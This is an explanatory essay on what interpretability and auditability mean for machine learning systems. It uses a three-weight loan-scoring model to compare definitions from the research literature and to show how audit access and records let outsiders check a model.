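# What interpretability and auditability mean for machine learning systems, and how they are related

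## What is a machine learning model, and why is it hard to know what it is doing?

Machine learning systems are the kind of software behind many loan decisions, medical image readers and chatbots, and people want them to be interpretable and auditable. Interpretability is roughly the degree to which people can understand how or why a system produces its outputs. Auditability is roughly the degree to which an independent party can check the system against a stated standard and support the conclusion with evidence. Writers dispute both definitions and whether the two words mean the same thing. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what these systems contain.

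A machine learning model is a mathematical function that takes numbers as input and produces numbers as output. Software first converts any text or images into numbers. A programmer chooses the function's general form, and a procedure called training uses data to set some of the numbers inside it, called parameters. In supervised learning, the most common approach for automated decisions, the data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, such as past loan applications and whether each borrower repaid. Training searches for parameter values that bring the model's outputs as close as possible, on average, to the recorded ones. A decision rule then turns the model's output into an action. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what people want from interpretable models, gives the example of a spam filter that discards any message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds a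 threshold.

### A loan model with three weights

Suppose a lender scores applicants like this:

score = 2 × income − 1 × debt + 2 × postcode index

The lender approves anyone whose score is positive. The postcode index is a number the lender assigns to each area. All three inputs are standardised, so zero is the average among applicants and one unit is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The parameters are the three weights 2, −1 and 2. The model is linear, so each input adds its own amount to the score regardless of the others, and one more unit of income always adds two points.

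An applicant has an income of 0.5, a debt of 0 and a postcode index of −1. Income adds one point, debt adds nothing, and the postcode subtracts two. The score is −1, so the lender refuses the loan.

The applicant wants to know the reason for the decision. The regulator wants to know whether the postcode affects decisions, since where people live can stand in for their ethnicity. The lender wants to know whether the model will work next year.

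This example is simplified but not unrealistic. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, reported training its credit models with logistic regression (a linear score converted into a probability) and cited interpretability as a motive. With only three weights, the applicant and the regulator can learn much of what they need through simple arithmetic. The applicant can work out that they would have got the loan but for the postcode, and the regulator can read the weight of 2 directly. The weights help the lender less, because they don't describe next year's applicants.

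### From three weights to millions

A neural network is a much larger function that developers build from many small units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The weights are again parameters. Programmers do not hand-code the features that the network detects. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes, and the early layers of an image network may come to detect edges while deeper layers combine those edges into faces or objects.

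The non-linear step makes the weights harder to interpret. A neuron might output income minus debt when the difference is positive, and zero otherwise. Extra income then raises the output for an applicant whose income exceeds their debt, but has no effect for one whose debt is much larger than their income. Even in a single neuron, then, how much income counts depends on the applicant. In a network with many layers, a typical weight multiplies some intermediate quantity that nobody named and that may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

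A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, in which an "attention" mechanism gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further by using chosen examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

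The developer can still print out every parameter, but the printout would not give the applicant, or anyone else, an answer. The same report, written by more than 100 independent experts, states that the inner workings of these models "remain poorly understood".

### What a test score leaves out

Developers usually test a model on data they set aside before training, which helps them catch a model that has merely memorised its training data. But the score measures only how well the model's answers match the right ones, and very different calculations can produce the same answers.

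In the loan example, suppose that every applicant's postcode index in the lender's records happened to equal their income figure. A second model with weights 4, −1 and 0 would ignore the postcode but give everyone on file the same score as the original, so the two models' test results would be identical. Their scores would differ only for people whose postcode index and income figure differ, such as the applicant above, whom the original refuses with a score of −1 and the second approves with a score of 2. Real records are never this neat, but a strong correlation also makes it hard to tell such models apart by their test results. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a classifier that labels every orange object a basketball, which will do very well on held-out images if basketballs are the only orange objects in the dataset.

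A large model with a very good score may still not have found the real rule. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary motion, where the rule is known. Under Newton's law, the gravitational force on a planet falls with the square of its distance from the sun. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. On held-out systems its R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. They then trained the model a little further to output the strength of the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of simulated systems yielded five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance between planet and sun. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and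 velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, pointed out that part of the trouble was the format of the data. The earlier model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate labels, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated as distant ones. They gave new transformers plain numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not compound, and varied how many past positions each model could use. They then searched the models' internal activity for simple combinations of values that tracked known physical quantities. In models that could use only the last two positions, these combinations tracked the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse less closely (about 0.9). In models that could use a hundred, they tracked the ellipse's dimensions more closely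 (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues conclude that the short-memory models calculate forces, as Newton did, while the long-memory ones fit a curve to the whole orbit, as Kepler did.

The curve-fitters also predicted better. Anyone who wanted a model that calculates gravity and chose by test score would have picked the wrong one.

It is less clear how much we can conclude from the internal evidence. Researchers may be able to read a quantity off a network's activity even if the network doesn't use it, a concern that Vafa and colleagues had already raised about probes of this kind. Probes also find only what somebody thought to look for, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Neither objection changes the narrower point that the accuracy figures alone were not enough to determine which method a model used.

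Developers commonly make a test set by splitting one body of data at random, so a lender's test applicants come from the same years, economy and towns as those in the training data. A high score is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar applicants, but weaker evidence of how it will perform next year. For general-purpose systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world.

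### Explanations

If the score isn't enough, a person can ask for an explanation of why a model gave an output or how it works in general. In *Managing explanations*, written for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) treat explainability as essential for accountability and consumer trust, and warn that deep learning and large language models are often difficult to explain.

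A local explanation covers one decision. For the refused applicant, it might be "Your income added one point and your postcode took off two." It holds at most for similar applicants, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants. Another common form is the counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. If only one input could change, the refused applicant would have needed a little over half a unit more income, the same rise in the postcode index, or a drop in debt of more than a full unit.

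Explanations also differ in where they come from. The loan model needs no separate explanation, because its formula is short enough for a person to follow from start to finish. For neural networks, people mostly rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. The method may list the most influential inputs, shade the parts of an image that affected the result, or point to similar past cases (this tumour looks malignant because it resembles those). It may also be a second model that generates a written justification. As *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* observes, the appeal is that developers can offer an explanation while keeping an opaque model and its accuracy.

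What they tell people may be wrong, however. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar idea from the American standards institute NIST, which uses the term "explanation accuracy" for an explanation that correctly reflects the reason for an output or the system's process. Suppose the lender's letter gives debt as the reason for the refusal. That sounds plausible, but it is unfaithful, because this applicant's debt was exactly average and did not change the score. The letter could still be useful to the applicant, since paying off a lot of debt would win the loan. Anyone with the formula can catch the error, but a large network has no short formula to check the letter against.

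### Access, and the parts of an audit

Whether someone can catch such an error depends on what they are allowed to see. Black-box access lets a regulator only send inputs and see outputs. The regulator can still invent two applicants who differ only in postcode and compare the results. This test distinguishes the lender's model from the lookalike with weights 4, −1 and 0, which was impossible using the lender's own records. If the regulator sees scores and knows that the model is a plain weighted sum, three invented applicants are enough to recover all three weights. If the system returns only "approved" or "refused", the regulator needs more applicants. No such shortcut exists for a large neural network, which has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

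White-box access is permission to inspect a model's parameters and internal activity. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access, for instance when an outsider may see the probabilities behind an answer but not the parameters. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead count training data as part of white-box access, so it can be unclear whether an auditor with "white-box access" could see the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit.

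An audit uses evidence to check something against claims or standards, and most of its vocabulary is older than machine learning. The International Organization for Standardization's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the audit criteria are met. The guidelines were written for organisations' policies and procedures, but the same terms apply to machine learning. The auditor does the checking, and the auditee is the organisation being checked. The criteria are the requirements the auditor checks against, whether they come from a law, a contract or the auditee's own policy. Evidence is verifiable information, including records and statements of fact. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, records findings of conformity or nonconformity,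 and draws a conclusion from all the findings.

An auditor can work for the organisation being audited. ISO recognises internal audits, audits by a customer or another interested party, and audits by independent bodies or public authorities, and it asks internal auditors to be independent of the function they examine where practicable. Brundage and colleagues propose a stricter standard for the most capable AI systems. They use "frontier AI auditing" only for rigorous third-party work with deep and secure access to non-public information, and they expect the report to include its scope, its reasoning and the conditions under which its conclusion holds.

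In the loan case, the regulator's examiner is the auditor and the lender is the auditee. The evidence might be the three weights, or a log of answers to invented applications. The examiner also needs a criterion, and the verdict depends on which one is used. Under a rule that the postcode must never change a decision, the refused applicant's file is enough for a finding of nonconformity, because the same person with an average postcode would have scored 1 and got the loan. To check a rule that approval rates must not differ too much between districts, the examiner would need the actual applications as well as the weights.

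## What does it mean to call a model interpretable?

Almost every definition of interpretability mentions human understanding. The definitions differ on what a person needs to understand (the calculation, a single decision, or what the output means for them), who that person is, and whether an explanation produced after training counts. The same model can therefore be interpretable under one definition but not another.

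### Understandable terms

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". This definition is broad enough to cover a short formula, a shaded image and a paragraph of text, so researchers with very different methods can use it to discuss a common goal.

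But the definition leaves "understandable" unexplained. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanation methods have no well-defined goal until someone works out what it means to understand a model or a decision. The definition also doesn't require the explanation to be true. The lender's letter that gives debt as the reason for the refusal is understandable, even though debt had no effect on the score.

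Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that explanation still lacks a formal definition, and they criticize researchers for mostly relying on the idea that "you'll know it when you see it". They propose to make the idea precise through testing, and describe three ways to test it.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. If the explanations are meant for doctors, researchers ask doctors to diagnose patients with them and measure whether the diagnoses improve. An important baseline is how much explanations written by other people would have helped. These studies test whether the system serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive, and success in a hospital may be weak evidence that the explanations would help in a bank.

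Human-grounded evaluation uses a simpler task that lay volunteers can do. In forward simulation, volunteers see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Given the three loan weights and an applicant with an income of 1, a debt of 1 and a postcode index of 0, a volunteer should calculate 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 and predict approval. In counterfactual simulation, volunteers say what would have to change to get a different output. Researchers can also ask people which of two explanations is better, but people may prefer the more persuasive one. A persuasive but misleading explanation is less likely to do well in forward simulation, because it can lead volunteers to wrong predictions. For example, someone who believed the letter about debt might predict that the letter's recipient would get the loan with half a unit less debt, when the score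 would still be negative, at −0.5.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers score models on a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of inputs with non-zero weights, instead of running studies with people. This is cheaper, but the score is meaningful only if earlier human studies have shown that the stand-in tracks understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask how to compare a model that uses few inputs with one that uses few stored examples. They suggest building a large grid of real tasks and explanation methods, measuring how well each method works on each task, and looking for the factors that matter. They guess that these factors include how much time the user has and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. They admit that filling in the grid would be expensive, since each cell needs its own study.

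### Transparency and post hoc explanation

Another approach is to look for properties of the model itself. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* finds that people who call a model interpretable may mean one of two things. One is transparency, which Lipton uses to mean understanding how the model works. This is stronger than the usual sense, in which a system is transparent if information about it is available, whether or not anyone understands it. The other is post hoc interpretability, which means getting useful information out of a trained model without necessarily learning how it works.

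Transparency can apply to the whole model, to its parts, or to the way it was trained. Lipton calls a whole model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters in a reasonable time. The loan model easily meets this standard. For other models, the answer can depend on whether we consider the model's size or the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If every path has 20 questions, the tree can have over a million end points, but each applicant's decision takes only 20 answers.

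A small neural network can also be more simulatable than a large linear model, contrary to the popular view that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications for each applicant, whereas a network that passes three inputs through two neurons to one output needs eight. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, because large enough ones are harder to follow than a compact network. People can disagree about what counts as a reasonable time to work through a model, but this hardly matters for a model with billions of parameters, because no one would have the patience to finish.

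A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The 10,000-input linear model could pass this test even though it fails the previous one. The loan model passes only if the lender explains how it assigns the postcode index, since an unexplained number attached to an area isn't an intuitive input.

Even an intuitive weight can mislead, because it can change with the choice of other inputs. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Suppose again that every applicant on the lender's file has a postcode index equal to their income figure. If the lender removes the postcode and retrains the model, the weight on income rises from 2 to 4, although nothing about income or repayment has changed. So "income counts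 for two points" describes this particular model, not how much income matters to repayment.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, training provably converges to a unique solution if no input duplicates another. The lender's odd records don't meet this condition, so the weights 2, −1, 2 and 4, −1, 0 fit them equally well. Developers have no such guarantee for deep networks.

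People have none of these forms of transparency. Nobody can step through a loan officer's neurons, and Lipton points out that people may make decisions by one process and explain them by another. If people are interpretable at all, it is in the post hoc sense. This is a good reason not to dismiss post hoc explanations, though it may equally be a reason to trust human decision-makers less. Lipton's terms distinguish what people mean by interpretability but do not establish which meaning is desirable.

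### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in the first place. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Rudin's definition of an interpretable model as one whose form developers constrain so that it is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of its field. For example, a lender might require that an applicant's score never fall when income rises and everything else stays the same. Rudin uses "explainable" for a black box with a second model attached to explain it.

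*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) quotes the core of the argument, which is that an explanation matching the original model completely would equal it and make the original unnecessary, while any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin and colleagues also compare the shaded image, a common form of explanation, to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on its roof and back garden without saying how. A wrong or incomplete explanation is a serious problem if someone's bail or medical treatment depends on the model's answer.

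The dilemma doesn't always hold, because an explanation can describe part of a model exactly without being a copy of the whole model. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. For positive inputs, "the output equals the input" is simpler than the full rule and contains no error. However, the user has to know where the simple rule stops working, and for a large network there is usually no way to prove this, so Rudin's worry still applies in practice.

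Leblanc raises two further difficulties. First, constraints such as a small number of inputs can turn training into a hard search problem, and one of the best methods for training decision trees still dates from 1984. Second, a readable model doesn't contain everything worth knowing. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet look very different on a graph but produce almost the same fitted line, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which dataset it came from. Likewise, the loan weights don't show which past borrowers influenced them most. Leblanc concludes that explanation methods are useful for interpretable models too, and that researchers are wrong to treat the two as substitutes.

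### Accuracy, relevance and the person asking

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. A definition that James Murdoch, Bin Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019 covers both. It describes interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model" (quoted in Beisbart and Räz 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*).

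*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) restates the three tests that come with the definition. Predictive accuracy requires the model to capture real relationships in the data, and Sanchez and Yu want evidence of this for important subgroups as well as on average. Descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, requires the interpretation to match what the model does. Relevance requires the interpretation to be useful to a particular audience for a given task. The letter about debt fails on descriptive accuracy. A printout of a language model's parameters has perfect descriptive accuracy but fails on relevance.

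These tests fill the gap in Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording by ruling out explanations that are understandable but false. The most debatable test is predictive accuracy. If the loan model predicts repayment badly, we learn nothing about borrowers from a perfect account of its weights. Yet a regulator may need that account precisely because the model is bad, and under a strict reading of the tests it would not count as a successful interpretation.

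Sanchez and Yu make these tests the lowest of five tiers in their TRUST framework. The second tier requires independent experts to review the interpretation method, preferably blinded and with some deliberately uninformative results mixed in. The third requires the method's outputs to stay stable under small changes and to mean the same thing to different readers. A statistician and a regulator, for example, may understand the word "bias" differently. The fourth requires tests on at least dozens of varied tasks, and the fifth requires a new experiment or intervention that confirms what the method suggested.

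Their main example is the iterative random forest, a method that trains many decision trees and keeps combinations of inputs that repeatedly appear together. In a study of heart disease, it produced five candidate genes and gene combinations, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. Sanchez and Yu grade the method "robust" on the first, third and fifth tiers and "partial" on the others. Laboratory confirmation is much stronger evidence than a reader's feeling of understanding. The high grades are less informative about the framework, because Yu helped develop the method, which inspired the framework's core principles. The tiers also grade methods of interpretation, so they don't establish whether a given model is interpretable.

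Relevance already depends on an audience. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) makes the audience part of the definition of interpretability, which it defines as the degree to which an agent gains, and can use, the information in a system's explanations and in what the system reveals about its workings and training data. The paper distinguishes six roles, and one person may hold several. At the lender, the *creators* build the model, the *operators* are customer-facing staff, and the *executors* are the senior staff responsible for decisions. The *decision-subject* is the applicant, the *data-subjects* are earlier borrowers whose records were used to train the model, and the *examiners* are the regulator's staff.

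These people want different things. The applicant may want to know how to get a better score, while the lender may fear that applicants who understand the model will game it. A data-subject may want to know what deleting their record would do. Deleting it does not change a neural network until the developer retrains the network. Explaining why one applicant was refused does not help the earlier borrowers, because they never see the model's outputs.

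Buchholz (2022) argues more generally in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that whether an explanation method is suitable depends on what it should explain, to whom and for what goal.

An audience-relative definition explains why the same three weights are informative to an examiner and possibly useless to an applicant. It also makes it easy for developers to call a model interpretable, because they can choose an expert enough audience. Leblanc calls interpretability an opinion, on which two judges can differ without either being wrong. That seems too strong, because once we fix the audience and the task, an experiment can measure whether those people can predict the model's outputs.

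### Interpretation and explanation

Beisbart and Räz treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, and note that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction. In NIST IR 8367, Broniatowski argues for separating them. On this view, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning in light of the system's purpose and the user's goals. If a car's warning light comes on, the explanation is that its software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should see a mechanic.

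The distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory in psychology, which holds that people form both a detailed record of what they see and a simple "gist" of what it means, and prefer to decide by the gist. Broniatowski imagines a system that puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5–10%. An explanation would list the patient's symptoms, multiply each by its weight and add up the results. An interpretation for the doctor would be that antibiotics almost certainly won't help and could cause side effects.

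Getting the gist right takes background knowledge. In another of the report's examples, one classifier is right 52.4% of the time on a two-way choice and another 26.7% of the time. A novice would choose the first, but an expert would notice that it is barely better than a coin flip and that reversing the second classifier's answers would make them right 73.3% of the time.

NIST's terms nearly reverse Rudin's. For Rudin, the three weights make the loan model interpretable. For Broniatowski, going through the weights gives an explanation, and the interpretation might be "you were refused this loan because of your area". The distinction is helpful because an applicant usually wants the interpretation, while a developer fixing a bug usually wants the weights. But an interpretation in this sense is a gist, which leaves out information and depends on values. A doctor with an unusually vulnerable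 patient might not regard a 5–10% chance as "almost certainly won't help", and Broniatowski accepts that an expert might prescribe anyway. A chatbot that answers in plain language could also do well by this definition even if nobody knows how it produces its answers, which is what people usually mean when they call it opaque.

Erasmus and colleagues separate the terms differently. They argue that every neural network is already explainable, since its parameters and input together entail its output. Added complexity makes this explanation harder to understand, but it remains an explanation. In their account, people interpret an explanation by turning it into one that is easier to understand, for instance by replacing an unexplained variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue", or by narrowing the explanation from all patients to one. Zerilli (2022) likewise treats interpretability as a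 property of explanations, not of systems.

Beisbart and Räz object that this departs from ordinary usage. Researchers who try to make a network interpretable usually want to understand the network, not simplify an explanation they already have. Still, Erasmus and colleagues do show that having a complete account of a model is different from understanding it.

### Mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and their interactions. It aims for an account that is both true of those internals and short enough to grasp. This standard of understanding resembles one from biology. In the philosophical account that Erasmus and colleagues describe, a mechanistic explanation identifies, without gaps, the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon. For example, an explanation of how cells make proteins names the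 molecules involved and describes what each one does from start to finish.

In a transformer, the entities might be neurons or attention heads (the units that carry out the attention step), and the activities are what these parts compute and pass on. Researchers call a group of parts that performs a task together a circuit. Understanding a behaviour in this sense doesn't require following every multiplication, but it does require more than a rule that happens to match the outputs. In the planetary-motion experiments, for instance, "this model calculates forces" was a claim about mechanism, while a near-perfect R² measured only fit. Researchers can seek such accounts for an existing language model, which is a major advantage over Rudin's approach.

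An account of a model's parts may still mean little to the people who need it. Sanchez and Yu discuss a language model that reads pathology reports and assigns a Gleason score, a grade used in prostate cancer. Researchers found a stable circuit of attention heads and listed the words that those heads attended to most. The highlighted text contained diagnostically relevant criteria and helped the urologists who reviewed it tell better models from worse ones. But a circuit describes the flow of a computation, and Sanchez and Yu found no clear evidence that clinicians can consistently translate this into a medical reason. They grade the method "partial" on the first four tiers. Researchers also have to intervene on the parts they name to show that those parts produce the model's output.

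### A formal definition for language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs, 2026) applies Rudin's approach to language models and defines it formally. The researchers make named concepts part of the model's calculation during training, instead of searching a finished network for human concepts.

They define a concept as a pair: a variable that the model computes with, and a "semantic card" that describes in plain language what the variable represents. The score that a model gives to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is called a logit. In their design, the logit for a token *y* splits into one contribution from each concept *c* and a remainder:

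ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept *c*, Σ sums over all concepts, and ρ(y) is the remainder that the concepts don't explain. The refused applicant's score has the same form. Income contributes 1, debt 0 and the postcode −2, which add up to −1 with no remainder.

A model is inherently interpretable if its training procedure produces models that meet five conditions. Whether a model qualifies always depends on the chosen type of attribution (such as contributions from concepts), the set of permitted interventions, the semantic cards, a tolerance ξ and a coverage threshold ζ.

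1. **Nativeness.** The variables in the attribution must be part of the computation that produces the output. The three loan inputs pass. A separate model that somebody trains later to imitate the lender's decisions would not.

2. **Agreement.** The attribution must predict what an intervention will do before anyone tries it. If Δℓ is the observed change in the logit and Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change, then |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ. Suppose "sports" contributes 1.5 to the logit for "goal". The attribution predicts that removing the concept will lower the logit by 1.5. If the logit actually falls by 1.4, the error is 0.1, which passes if ξ is 0.2. When the output is a plain sum of contributions, as in the loan model, the error is zero.

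3. **Validity.** The interventions must put the model in states that its training covered. Otherwise the result shows how the model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, and not what the removed part normally does. If every past applicant's postcode index equals their income, changing the postcode alone creates an applicant unlike any in training, so even the loan model fails. Madsen and colleagues' language model learns by filling in hidden tokens, so hiding a word to see what changes is a familiar situation for it.

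4. **Interpretation.** Each card must accurately describe what its variable encodes. If a variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, the attribution can predict every intervention correctly and still mislead the reader.

5. **Coverage.** The named variables must account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the developer must report the remainder. If concepts supply 4 points of a logit of 5, coverage is 80%.

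Madsen and colleagues call the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. The definition is strict enough to exclude common tools. Probes can pick up information that the network never uses, so they can fail on agreement. Sparse autoencoders, which redescribe a network's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, have a similar weakness. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points yield different features. Either tool may sometimes give the right answer, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

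To show that the conditions are practical, they trained Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer built on a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The concept layer has 4% of the parameters. On average benchmark performance, the model came within roughly 10% of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is good evidence that a language model can be both capable and interpretable by design, at least at this size.

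However, the guarantee is narrow, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the entire model. A user can learn that "sports" raised the score for "goal", but not how the large network underneath came to treat the text as being about sports. The label also means little without the thresholds. With ζ set at 10%, a model could qualify even if the concepts left 90% of each prediction unexplained.

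The definitions give these verdicts on the loan model and on a standard large language model:

| Definition | Loan model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable terms (Doshi-Velez and Kim) | Yes | Partly: explanations are easy to produce but may be false |
| Simulatability (*The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) | Yes | No |
| Decomposability (same article) | Yes, if the lender explains the postcode index | No |
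| Algorithmic transparency (same article) | Yes, unless inputs duplicate each other | No |
| Post hoc interpretability (same article) | Possible, but hardly needed | Yes, with uncertain faithfulness |
| Understandable by construction (Rudin) | Yes | No |
| Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy, relevance (Murdoch and colleagues) | Only if it predicts repayment | Depends on the method and task |
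| Interpretable to someone (Tomsett and colleagues) | To an examiner with the weights; perhaps not to an applicant | Varies by role; little for most users |
| Meaning in context (Broniatowski) | Only once someone puts the score in context | Often, when it answers in plain language |
| Mechanistic account | Yes, trivially | For some behaviours |
| Inherent interpretability (Madsen and colleagues) | Yes, if training covered the changes tested | No, but Steerling-8B is designed to qualify |

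### Is there a single problem here?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan would regard this list as a sign that the concept is unclear. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretable" and related words lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate definition, nobody can check whether a technical property, such as having few weights, captures the concept. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, explains that it isn't clear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings or the justification. Someone could understand one of these without understanding the others. Krishnan compares a causal account of a network to the answer of a person who, when asked why they gave a particular response, describes how their neurons are firing.

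Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to something else, such as justified decisions or non-discrimination. People who treat opacity as the problem have mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and may overlook other solutions. For instance, the regulator's test with paired applications that differ only in postcode works whether or not anyone understands the model.

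*Justifiability and AI* similarly defends justifiability as a goal in place of post hoc explanation. It uses a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which actually led to an action, and normative reasons, which count in favour of it. The loan weights reveal something like a motivating reason, because they show that the postcode made the difference to the decision. But we could understand the weights fully and still not know whether a postcode is a good reason to refuse someone a loan.

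Erasmus and colleagues find Krishnan's point about alternative solutions compelling, but deny that it is a reason to stop defining interpretability. If people confuse several concepts, that may be a reason to define them better. Krishnan says that the paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", which is a more limited position than some summaries suggest.

Beisbart and Räz reply that interpretability might have value in itself, though they concede that the obvious argument for this is weak, because scientists want to understand only phenomena worth studying. Their better reply compares interpretability to money. Money is only a means, but it would be strange to advise someone to ignore it and pursue each of its uses directly.

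The comparison works best when people know what they are looking for. If the regulator's question is about postcodes, the paired applications take less work and are more convincing than a theory of the model. If the regulator suspects that something is wrong but can't say what, there is no specific test to run, and understanding the model might reveal a fault nobody thought to test for. Doshi-Velez and Kim give much the same reason for wanting interpretability, which is that people often can't state in advance everything they need from a system.

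Krishnan's complaint about vagueness holds up less well now, since a forward-simulation test and the five conditions for language models are both fairly precise. But they specify different properties, so calling a model "interpretable" without saying which is meant still conveys very little. For example, a lender who tells a regulator that its model "is interpretable" has given the regulator almost nothing to check. The regulator could quickly test a more specific claim, such as "your staff can work out any applicant's score by hand from these three weights."

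## What does it mean to call a system auditable?

A lender's claim that its staff can work out any applicant's score by hand helps a regulator only if someone outside the lender can check it. An outsider may be unable to do so because the lender has deleted last year's applications, forbids test applications in its terms of use, or no longer knows which version of the model was running in March. Definitions of auditability are attempts to specify what must be in place for an outsider to check such claims. Some writers ask mainly for access and others for records, while a few ask for something closer to a well-behaved model or a well-organised company.

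### Access for outsiders

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, treats auditability as a kind of disclosure. Under its principles, which come from the FAT/ML community (fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning), developers should "enable interested third parties to probe, understand, and review" what an algorithm does. To do this, they should document an interface that outsiders can query, supply sample data if an audit needs it, and write terms of service that allow researchers to run automated audits.

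Access need not be open to everyone. Diakopoulos and colleagues ask developers to consider whether sensitive information calls for a designated third party to do the auditing, and how to allow audits without opening the system to manipulation. For example, if a lender answers unlimited test applications, fraudsters can learn what to write on a real one.

Explainability is a separate principle in the same document and concerns non-technical explanations to users. A lender could meet it by sending clear refusal letters and still fail on auditability by blocking test applications.

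### Records

The lender could satisfy this definition with a web page that accepts invented applications and returns scores, but the page would show only how the current model behaves. Suppose that in March the lender refused the applicant from the earlier example, and in June it retrained the model, changing its weights to 4, −1 and 0. When the applicant complains in September, the page returns a score of 2 and an approval, so an examiner who relied on it would find nothing wrong.

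The examiner needs records from March to settle the complaint. In *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems*, written for the computing society ACM, Baeza-Yates and Matthews (2022) call on managers to record data, models, algorithms and decisions so that auditors can examine them and replicate the results when someone suspects or alleges harm. With the March weights and the applicant's file, the examiner can repeat the calculation, get −1 and see how the postcode affected the result.

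Baeza-Yates and Matthews also hold organisations accountable for an algorithm's decisions even when nobody can explain in detail how it reached them. Records are useful in these cases too. If the lender had kept the neural network, the application and the right software, an examiner could rerun the network on the application and confirm the refusal without learning the reason for it. Baeza-Yates and Matthews accept that trade secrets and privacy can justify giving access only to qualified people, but not limiting third-party scrutiny itself.

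"Reviewability", a term from a 2021 paper by Cobbe and colleagues, covers more than the model and its decisions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes it as requiring established processes for technical and organisational documentation, and access to logs that show how people used the system. For the lender, these records might show who approved the June retraining and how often staff overrode the score.

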